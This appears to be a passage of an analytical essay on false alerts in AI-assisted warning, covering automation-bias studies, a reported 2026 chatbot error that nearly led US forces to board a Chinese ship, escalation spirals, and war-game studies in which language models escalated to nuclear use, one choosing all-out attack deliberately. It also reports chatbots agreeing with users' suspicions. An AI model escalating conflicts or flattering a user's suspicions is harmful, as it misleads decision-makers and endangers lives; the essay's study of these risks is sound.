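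When 4.5 per cent of alerts are true, an officer is right to doubt each one, so rejecting an alert is not always a sign of bias. But she would be wrong to leave an alert unchecked because she doubts it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing everyone on board. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overruled it. Petrov also overruled a machine, and he was right, so a rule of always trusting the human or always trusting the machine would have failed in one of these cases.

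More accurate software may not solve the problem. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. People seem to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. A warning system that stays silent through years of ordinary exercises may have this effect, because its silence will have been correct almost every day.

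### An experiment with cadets

Kahn and colleagues measured both kinds of error in the same people. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To make the groups similar, they kept only survey respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

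Each participant looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which the picture was partly obscured and they had a limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

After most answers, the participant received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the participant could then keep the first answer or change it. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

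| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| – from a well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| – from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| – from an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| – from a human | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
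| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. (The paper's summary statistics give higher switching rates, 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, without explaining the discrepancy.) Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made no significant difference in either group. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. The adviser's testing status hardly affected the young public sample, although it did affect people in the full survey of 9,000.

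For the analysis of right and wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier rounds, in which a participant could work out the answer from the picture. The public followed wrong AI advice in 143 of 1,592 such rounds and the cadets in 20 of 516. These totals include rounds in which the advice was right, so rates based only on rounds with wrong advice better show how often people follow it. Those rates, adjusted for differences between participants, are about twice as high, at an estimated 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

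The results for correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. But the number of rounds implies that their count of rejections includes participants who were right from the start and had nothing to change. Of the 516 cadet rounds, about 258 should have had correct advice, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. If they were right at first about as often as they were during practice, they already agreed with the advice in roughly 200 of those 229 rounds. That would leave about 30 real rejections in the 60 or so rounds where a cadet needed the advice.

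A rejection rate of about half would still be high, but that figure is a rough guess because the practice rounds had no time limit. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that these cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but much weaker evidence about how much either group distrusted correct advice.

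The study also cannot show why the cadets did better. West Point teaches its students about AI, and the cadets knew more about it than the public sample and were more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people. But nobody assigned students to West Point at random, and the cadets were also far better at the task. The public sample scored 52 per cent on a question with two possible answers, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. The difference between the groups persisted after adjustment for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. A trial that gave the training to only some cadets would better test whether the training helps.

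### From cadets to senior officials

A minister judging the island alert faces a very different task from the cadets, who had seconds, a picture and an answer they could verify. Ministers have days and several advisers, but no picture shows whether the rival intends to stay after the tenth day. The five harder rounds were the most like the ministers' task because participants could not always verify the answer, but the analysis of wrong advice had to exclude those rounds for the same reason.

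The base rates also differ. The advice was as likely to be right as wrong, whereas a blockade alert at the loose setting is false about 95 per cent of the time. The cadets also knew whether the adviser was an AI and how much testing it had undergone. A minister usually hears a briefing from an official who has read an analyst's report, which may rely on a model. The minister may trust the briefing completely without having any opinion of the model.

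Rank and responsibility could push officials either way. They have more experience and much more to lose than a cadet in a survey, and they can ask questions that the cadet cannot. They also work in groups, where a junior analyst may hesitate to contradict a general who likes the alert. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation may instruct people, through its procedures, to trust the software more than it deserves, a problem that individual training would not fix.

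The experiment did not test errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before receiving advice. These errors may be the more important kind of automation bias for strategic warning. A government that has bought an expensive warning system will be tempted to treat the absence of an alert as evidence of safety, even when the rival has designed its preparations to avoid triggering one.

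Chatbots add another difficulty because they produce fluent arguments for their answers. Defense One (2026) describes a study from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The article also describes a Princeton study in which a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gave them false confidence. If an analyst already suspects a blockade and asks a chatbot whether the evidence supports one, the chatbot may simply agree, leaving her more confident without any new evidence.

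### Repeated false alarms

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment with simpler alarms. Repeated alarms interrupted students during a demanding task, and 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were genuine. Most of the others answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

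Matching is usually a bad strategy, although it feels like a sensible compromise. If the student cannot tell true alarms from false ones, either every alarm is worth answering or none is. About one in 22 of the island's alerts is real, so an officer who used matching would investigate about one in 22 and would probably ignore the real one. The experiment did not test alarms this unreliable, so this example only illustrates the danger.

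Professionals with their own sources of information may be less likely to start ignoring true alerts after many false ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft coming too close together. About 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored the true ones or reacted to them more slowly. Often they had told a pilot to change course before the alert sounded.

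The controllers were already watching the aircraft, so they did not need the alarm to know what was happening. They also saw enough real conflicts between aircraft to stay in practice. An island duty officer has neither advantage unless her government gives her direct access to the underlying reports and regularly tests her with invented cases. The tests must stay clearly separate from live data, because mixing the two caused a false alarm at NORAD in 1979.

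### Rare targets and graded alarms

People also miss things because those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a little like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. After long runs of pictures without a tool, they gave up on each search sooner.

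*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, by Fleck and Mitroff (2007), suggests a partial remedy. They found that many of these misses were hasty responses: people had seen the target but pressed the "no" key too quickly. When people could correct their last answer, they caught many of the mistakes. Review of a gray-zone alert can allow similar corrections, because an officer who dismisses the fleet on Monday can look again on Tuesday. But because the remedy works by correcting hasty answers, it does less for an analyst who has looked at the loaded ships, thought carefully and concluded that they are part of an exercise.

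A graded alarm gives the reviewer more information than a yes or no. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people steer a marker on a screen while monitoring four changing numbers for signs of trouble. An automatic monitor used colours or spoken phrases to indicate how likely trouble was. The graded signals helped participants divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

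The island's software could combine its two settings by marking a reading red if it passes the strict setting and amber if it passes only the loose one. Over 1,000 days, it would issue about 1.6 red alerts, 38 per cent of them true, and about 19 amber alerts, fewer than 2 per cent of them true. The officer could then stop all other work for a red alert and spend an afternoon on an amber one.

The danger is that the person receiving the alerts starts to ignore amber ones. The government would then in effect have moved to the strict setting without deciding to. More than a third of the blockades would appear only as amber alerts, and a rival that tries to look ordinary would increase that share. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a response is justified once the probability of a blockade reaches 1 per cent, so even an amber alert deserves one. Grading helps if each colour has its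 own task.

### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

A recent American case shows how several people can fail to catch a machine's false claim. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

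The claim came from a chatbot. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and secret intercepted signals, and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.

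The military prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air. Shortly before the operation was to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the chatbot's part in it. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* adds that they checked the original data and found that it did not support the identification of the cargo. They called off the boarding.

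This was an analyst's query, with no automatic alert, running score or threshold, so the case provides no evidence about how often warning software gives false alarms. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project makes a similar distinction in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, saying that the tool was a chatbot not designed for choosing targets. The case is still relevant to the later steps, in which people receive a machine's conclusion and decide whether to believe it.

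The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because the standard format made a chatbot's answer look like the work of an intelligence service. Officers are used to relying on reports in that format. The officials who ordered the preparations apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. If so, they were not showing automation bias in the usual sense, because they thought they were trusting a person. The cadets at West Point could discount an adviser that was still in testing only because someone had told them about the testing. Rules for labelling AI-assisted intelligence are meant to give readers the information they need to do the same.

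Nobody outside the government knows why the analyst accepted the answer. The obvious guess is automation bias, but the analyst may also have been rushed. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that intelligence officials told CNN the spread of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster. One source said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying their output.

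According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several of CNN's sources also thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. The West Point results do not contradict this view, because both groups in that study were young. But they suggest that young people are not necessarily credulous, at least on a task they have practised.

### How solid is the account?

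The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's story relies on four unnamed sources. The ship's name and the date are not public. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform, only as a possibility.

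Retellings of the story also disagree about how the chatbot got the secret intelligence, which affects the remedy. Most say it combined public sources with secret signals intelligence held by the government, which suggests that it could search official databases. The Indian Express reports that the analyst fed it the secret material. If the chatbot searched the databases itself, an agency would need to examine what it retrieves and how it matches records. If the analyst supplied the material, the agency would also need to ask what the analyst included and left out.

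No official account appears to be public. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's request for comment. The Western Journal attributes the episode to the Department of War, but Lynch, whom it interviewed, based his remarks on "public-facing reports".

Within two days of CNN's story, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had asked for an investigation, according to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). They wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the records of this case, the Minab school strike and any similar undisclosed failures. Their letter relies on public reports and does not independently establish what happened, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The request gives the story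 some credibility because it came from senior members of the intelligence and defence committees, but they have not confirmed the story.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is an opinion about what China would have done, and Perfil rightly observes that there is too little public evidence to judge it. The Chinese reaction is of little help in judging it. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese scholars. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, blames putting speed before verification, and some of CNN's American sources seem to agree.

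It would be most useful to learn what prompted the late check. If American procedure requires someone to re-examine the source material before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though uncomfortably late. If an official just happened to ask where the claim came from, the outcome was luck, and the next false report may get through. An inspector general could find out by interviewing a handful of people.

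An earlier check would probably have been easy, since the manifest existed and a slow cargo ship left time to read it. But the people involved may now distrust any report that a chatbot helped to write. If the next such report is about a ship that really is carrying nuclear components, a reviewer would be wrong to reject it for that reason alone. It would be better to check the manifest in both cases.

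## How a false alert could lead to escalation

A false alert that survives review can cause a crisis only if the government acts on it and the rival notices. Suppose the island's ministers accept the score of 74. They move missile batteries to the coast, send patrol boats to watch the fleet and ask an ally to send a destroyer. The rival's admiral, who is running a training exercise, learns that his ships are now within range of the missiles. He calls for fighter cover and orders two submarines that were due to go home to stay. The island's software detects the fighters and submarines, and the score rises. Ministers who doubted the first alert now think it was right.

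Apart from the first mistake, everyone acted sensibly. The ministers were guarding against a very damaging blockade, and the admiral was protecting his crews from missiles. But the evidence that now convinces the ministers exists only because of their own actions.

### Phua's argument and its origins

Dennis Phua's commentary for RSIS discusses this problem in AI-assisted warning. He separates warning, which software can speed up, from interpretation, which is harder to hurry because leaders have to weigh competing explanations, consult allies and consider how their own actions will look. He observes that leaders often need less confidence to respond than to interpret. A minister who doubts that a blockade is coming may still order more surveillance because doing nothing seems riskier, and the cost rule would often support that choice.

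The rival may interpret each precaution differently from the government that took it. A deployment meant to keep options open can look like preparation to escalate, and extra surveillance can look like a search for targets. Talks with allies may convince the rival that a coalition is forming against it. Ministers who have publicly promised to stand firm will also find it harder to accept an innocent explanation later.

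Phua thinks faster warning could increase the risk of escalation, even with reliable software and careful operators, because governments would have less time to test their interpretations before they act. He argues this without measurements and accepts that the missile alarms of 1983 and 1995 do not show that AI will produce similar crises.

His argument builds on an older idea, the security dilemma, in which a measure that makes one state safer can make its neighbour less safe, even if neither wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the best-known accounts of it in the 1970s. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises Jervis's view that leaders' cognitive biases distort how they interpret a rival's intentions, often producing a spiral of hostility from harmless beginnings. Leaders know their own precautions are defensive and tend to assume the rival knows it too,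 so they take the rival's reaction as a sign of aggression.

Jervis contrasted this spiral with the deterrence model, in which an aggressor advances because its target looks weak. Reassurance calms a frightened rival but may encourage an aggressive one, and a government with an ambiguous alert does not know which it faces. He also argued that the security dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Short-range coastal missiles that cannot reach the rival's ports are fairly easy to recognise as defensive, but patrol boats in the middle of the rival's fleet are not.

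### Schelling's two models

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether even rational opponents could be subject to a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear of what the other fears makes an attack more likely. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

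Schelling's first model, which did not produce the multiplier, scores peace as 1, a simultaneous attack as 0, a successful surprise attack as *h* and being surprised as −*h*. Each side has a known probability, *P*, of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake. Two calculating opponents will both hold back if *P* is below 1 − *h* for each.

When *h* is 0.5, the limit is 50 per cent. If *P* is 20 per cent on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 to each and attacking a restrained opponent is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If *P* is 80 per cent, the values are 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. In this model, fear either makes no difference to the decision or makes attack certain, rather than building up gradually.

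The multiplier appeared when Schelling added imperfect warning systems to his analysis. A system may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. A government that becomes more worried about an attack will demand less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent then has more to fear and may also demand less evidence. Schelling found that this process settles down only if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than 1.

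When one government lowers its threshold, its opponent will not necessarily do the same. A government with a lower threshold is harder to surprise, so an accidental attack on it would be worse for the opponent, which gives the opponent some reason to be more careful. But in the model, both sides usually choose lower thresholds than would be best for them jointly. An agreement to raise them is hard to enforce because neither side can observe how much evidence the other will demand in a crisis.

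In Schelling's model, two sides with identical systems and an equal likelihood of attacking deliberately would be better off without warning systems. That result assumes that false alarms trigger attacks, but a false gray-zone alert is more likely to trigger patrols and telephone calls. His condition for stability still applies to these smaller reactions.

### When the loop grows and when it dies out

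Suppose the island's software counted some landing ships twice. The landing-ship indicator should have been 65 instead of 90, which would have made the total 64, below the alert threshold of 70. The larger state has a similar system that counts missile deployments, patrols and allied visits as signs that the island is about to attack the fleet.

Assume that for every point its own score rises, each government takes precautions that add a fixed number of points to the other's score. Call that number its reaction. If the smaller state's reaction is 0.5, the 10-point error adds 5 points to the larger state's score. If the larger state's reaction is 0.8, its precautions then add 4 points to the smaller state's score. The next exchange adds 1.6 points and the one after that 0.64, because each rise is 0.4 times the last, and 0.4 is the product of the two reactions. As long as the product is below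 1, the total rise is:

total rise = initial error / (1 − product of reactions)

Here that is 10 / 0.6, or about 16.7 points. If the product is 1 or more, the score keeps rising until it reaches the top of the scale or a government changes its behaviour.

| Smaller state's score | Both cautious (0.5 and 0.8) | One overreacts (1.25 and 0.4) | Both overreact (1.25 and 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 64 | 64 | 64 |
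| After the counting error | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| After one exchange | 78 | 79 | 89 |
| After two exchanges | 79.6 | 81.5 | 100 (maximum) |
| Eventually | 80.7 | 84 | 100 |

One government can stop the loop even if the other overreacts, as long as its own reaction is weak enough to keep the product of the two reactions below 1. If it does nothing visible, its reaction is zero and the loop ends at once.

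Analysts may find the original error too late for a correction to end the alert. If they remove the duplicate ships after one exchange between two cautious governments, the score falls from 78 to 68, and the alert ends. If both governments overreact, the same correction lowers the score from 89 to 79, which is still above the threshold even though every ship now in the count is real.

The size of a reaction depends on how much a government does in response to its own score, how much of that the rival can see, and how heavily the rival's software weights it. A telephone call to an ally may add nothing to the rival's score, while a missile battery on the coast may add a great deal. Analysts may not have time to find the duplicate ships if exchanges are a few minutes apart rather than a week.

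Real governments also react only when a perceived threat passes some threshold, so a false alarm that is harmless in a quiet year can be dangerous in a crisis. If the larger state's threshold is 70 and its score normally stands at 50, a 5-point rise from the patrol boats doesn't trigger an alert, and the loop ends. In a tense month, when the score already stands at 67, the same rise triggers one.

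Both scores can fall again if the precautions end on a fixed date, but if each side keeps its forces in place until the other withdraws, the scores can stay high long after the exercise should have ended.

Allies' involvement adds more reactions. If an ally sends a destroyer, the larger state's software may count it as a second threat, and the ally's own warning system may then count the larger state's response as a threat too.

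A government that can withstand a mistake has less reason to react strongly. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called for nuclear forces that could survive an attack and so did not have to react immediately to a warning. The island's equivalent might be several months of stored food and fuel. Those supplies would reduce the harm from a delayed response to a real blockade, so ministers could wait for better evidence.

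### When the rival's reaction looks like confirmation

The two governments could also enter the loop by misusing the odds formula. Suppose analysts put the chance of a blockade at 5 per cent after the alert, and then the rival sends more ships. The analysts think the rival would do this in 80 per cent of real blockades but in only 10 per cent of ordinary exercises. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8, which raises the chance of a blockade to about 30 per cent.

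But this is no longer an ordinary exercise, because the smaller state has moved missiles to the coast. A rival with no hostile plan might respond by sending reinforcements in 70 per cent of such exercises. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 80 divided by 70, or about 1.1, and the chance of a blockade rises only to about 6 per cent. Analysts can make this correction only if they know what their own forces did and when the rival found out. If the navy keeps its movements secret from the warning centre, the analysts will probably overestimate the threat.

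Analysts can also make the opposite mistake. A rival that really is planning a blockade can present its final preparations as a response to the missiles, and analysts who worry about provoking it may accept that explanation. They should look for activity that the precautions would not have prompted, such as printing notices that tell merchant ships to turn back.

### Able Archer 83

The best-known historical test of this loop is Able Archer 83, the November 1983 run of an annual exercise in which NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came about six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, while the KGB was pursuing Operation RYAN. If Soviet commanders mistook the exercise for preparation for a real strike, a routine event led them to take precautions that NATO could see.

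The argument that the danger was serious rests largely on what Soviet forces did. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that air units in East Germany and Poland went on an unusual alert, including some aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons. The board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

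American officers in Europe noticed some of this activity. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised his commander not to raise the American alert level in response. The American reaction was zero in the terms of the two-sided example, and the exercise ended as planned. The Board thought the officers had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told them how worried the Soviet Union might be.

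Miles, the historian who doubts that RYAN was operating in 1983, sees much less danger. His research in Warsaw Pact archives suggests that the Soviet Union's allies observed Able Archer calmly. They knew the exercise from earlier years, and their records do not show governments expecting an attack. Gordievsky, the main source for the claim that war nearly broke out, could not directly observe decisions in Moscow.

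The alert and the calm records are compatible. A Soviet commander who put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent might still have armed some aircraft, consistent with the cost rule, so an alert is poor evidence that Moscow expected war. Calm reports from allied governments don't rule out fear among Soviet commanders either. Miles is more convincing on how close war was, because there is very little evidence that Soviet leaders nearly attacked. The Board's evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that an exercise can coincide with visible precautions on the other side.

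No one knows what would have happened if the Americans had raised their own alert level during Able Archer. Perroots's advice looks wise partly because no attack came. If the Soviet aircraft had been preparing to strike, historians would probably group him with the Israeli analysts who called the risk of war low in October 1973.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

More recent evidence comes from Payne's study, published in February 2026, in which three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

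On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved at the same time, picking from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a hidden value up to 1,000. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values, and a large enough lead won the game.

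Payne also included accidents. When a model chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The model that had the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw an ordinary escalation. About 86 per cent of the games included at least one accident. These accidents are the part of the design closest to a false indicator, because the opponent had to judge a real action without knowing its cause.

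The models escalated readily. Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and that 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose slightly lower levels that accidents then raised to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, although the models sometimes reduced the violence.

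Nuclear-level actions, including threats, rarely calmed the opponent, which de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 recorded. After the actual use of nuclear weapons, it de-escalated in 18 per cent of cases according to the main text, or 14 per cent according to the appendix. Either figure suggests that, at least under these rules, a forceful response was more likely to bring another escalation than a retreat.

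The same starting crisis could escalate very differently. In a scenario about keeping allies' trust, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This fits the two-sided example, in which the outcome depends on how strongly both sides react. But GPT-5.2 was restrained mainly in games without a deadline, where its median peak action was 175, compared with 900 in games with one.

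### What the simulations leave out

The percentages are a poor guide to how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, since the side that acted more aggressively gained territory. Many briefings also described backing down as disastrous, and in some games the side that was behind at the deadline lost everything. Twenty-one games are too few for firm statistics, each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

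The study tested models that chose actions on behalf of leaders in games that each began with a crisis. The models never had to judge from ship tracks or satellite images whether a crisis existed, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for quiet periods.

The models' predictions provide a little evidence about misjudgement. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated how far its opponents would escalate by 43 points and Gemini overestimated it by 55, while Claude's average error was close to zero. A government that relied on a model with GPT-5.2's bias would risk missing real escalation more often, while Gemini's bias would lead to more false alarms. If two governments each used one of these two models, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same events.

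One scenario came closer to a strategic warning, with a briefing that intelligence agencies were highly confident the opponent was preparing a nuclear first strike. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. In another, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, because its file on the opponent had significant gaps and acting on bad intelligence could cause the war it was trying to prevent. Gemini, its opponent, also de-escalated, and Claude later took advantage of this to win.

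This shows that two models can respond very differently to the same alarming intelligence. It does not measure the effect of the warning, because Payne did not run the same scenario without it. A better test would give some players a false alert and others none, and let both groups ask questions before they act.

### How better warning could prevent escalation

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a debate over whether AI will make crises safer. Some scholars argue that it will, because they expect more accurate and timely warning to give leaders more time to think. The other side fears that machines will escalate before people can intervene. The paper's experiments, with British members of parliament and the public, tested threats to launch nuclear weapons automatically, so the results cannot settle whether AI-assisted warning would make crises safer.

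The claim about time is plausible for gray-zone coercion. If the island's software detects preparations two weeks before a blockade instead of two days, ministers can send an envoy before they need to send ships. With only two days, they may feel they have to do both at once. But an earlier alert helps only if they use the extra time to ask questions. If forces move automatically after an alert, the rival just has longer to react to them.

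Better classification could also prevent some loops from starting. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, expects software that sorts images and signals to become important for early warning, including for detecting unusual troop movements. If such software halved the number of false alerts, it would halve the chances for a loop to begin. But both governments would react just as strongly to the remaining alerts unless the software also helped analysts recognise the rival's defensive precautions.

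A state can also benefit when its rival has a good warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. If the larger state can see clearly that no missiles are about to be fired, its admiral has less reason to ask for fighters. But the same clear view would also help him plan a blockade.

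Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time it played another model, and its opponents often escalated because they had learned to expect restraint. Payne's scoring punished restraint heavily, but the mechanism is familiar from real deterrence. If the rival is planning a blockade and sees the smaller state ignore its ships, it may conclude that the blockade will be easy. A visible precaution could prevent that attack, although it might provoke a more frightened rival to attack.

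Leaders also absorb many incidents without escalating. Kunertova cites research by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, who found that cyberattacks can restrain escalation, and by Erik Lin-Greenberg, whose wargames suggested that attacks on large drones are less likely to escalate than attacks on crewed aircraft. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that no Cold War proxy war became a direct war between the great powers. They credit this partly to communication between the two sides and to decision times measured in hours. They also think that some of these wars came close to becoming direct wars, so they do not treat the record as proof of low risk.

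### The Atlantic Council's workshop

Kunertova's report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes a closed workshop where policy specialists and scholars discussed seven possible responses to a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. Diplomacy and electronic warfare tended to come first, often together, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. The group thought a nuclear weapon designed to disable electronics was the least likely response and the most escalatory.

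The participants concluded that using AI would not in itself make an attack more escalatory, and that the target, the physical damage and the casualties would matter more. But they thought that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity could make inadvertent escalation more likely. Officials under time pressure may depend more on output that an enemy has corrupted, and may be unable to tell interference from an ordinary malfunction.

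These expert opinions concern an open attack, in which everyone could see the damage. A false gray-zone alert involves no damage, so the rival can respond only to the precautions. The participants judged troops close to an adversary to be more escalatory than a swarm of AI-powered drones. If they are right about what drives escalation, the choice of precaution, such as where the island's ministers send their patrol boats, matters far more than whether the rival learns that an algorithm raised the alarm.

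### Two separate probabilities

The chance of a false alert is much higher than the chance that a false alert causes escalation. Kempkey and colleagues similarly break the risk that a smaller war draws in great powers into steps. They multiply the rate of such wars by the rate of great-power involvement, the rate of escalation and the share of cases in which nobody manages to de-escalate. The same kind of calculation works for the island. The figures below are invented, except for the number of false alerts, which comes from the loose setting in the earlier example.

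| | Calm period | Tense period |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts in 1,000 days | 20 | 20 |
| Share that reviewers pass on | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those that lead to a visible military move | 25% | 50% |
| Share of those moves that the rival answers with its own forces | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those exchanges that neither side calms | 10% | 25% |
| Expected escalations in 1,000 days | 0.01 | 0.625 |

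A false alert would cause an escalation about once every 270 years in the calm period and about once every four years in the tense period, if the tension lasted that long. The number of false alerts is the same in both columns, so this difference would not show up in a supplier's false-alarm rate.

The same visible moves also protect against real blockades. Under the earlier assumptions, reviewers would pass on about 0.86 true alerts in 1,000 days. The government would make a visible move in response to about 0.2 of them in the calm period and 0.4 in the tense one. In the calm period, such moves would be made in response to a real blockade about 20 times as often as they caused an escalation. In the tense period, they would cause escalation more often than they were made in response to a real blockade, although real blockades would probably be more common then.

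Governments could measure the chance of a false alert fairly directly, as American counts of missile alarms show, but no such data are public for gray-zone systems in use. Experiments on automation bias provide some evidence about how people review alerts, though the participants had simpler tasks than a minister does.

There is much less evidence about what happens after a government responds. Aircraft took off in response to the false report about the Chinese ship, but officials called off the boarding, so no one saw how China would have reacted to it. Able Archer provides one disputed example of a Soviet reaction and none of an American reply. The hundreds of reactions in Payne's games all came from language models playing under rules that rewarded escalation, and the Atlantic Council's workshop collected judgements about a different kind of event. None of this supports a numerical estimate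 of how often a false gray-zone alert would lead to a clash.

Kempkey and colleagues judge it somewhat likely that AI will make great-power war more probable through proxy wars and alliances, because it may draw great powers in and leave less time to calm a crisis. They add that AI tools for crisis management could limit this effect. They also note that their judgements are about whether a risk will rise or fall, and do not imply a large change.

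## Safeguards for alerts and for the response to them

A government can lower the risk from a false alert without knowing exactly how large that risk is. It can test the software, check each alert before acting on it, prefer responses it can undo, and ask the rival what its fleet is doing. Most of these safeguards could also delay or suppress a correct warning, so the government has to consider how each one affects both false alerts and correct warnings.

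### Tests before and after purchase

The basic test is to run the software on past crises, giving it only the information that was available on each day. The test also needs cases in which nothing happened, such as earlier autumn exercises around the island. A language model has already been trained on accounts of how October 1973 ended, so testers have to use events that happened after its training data ends, as Li and colleagues did, or disguise the old ones.

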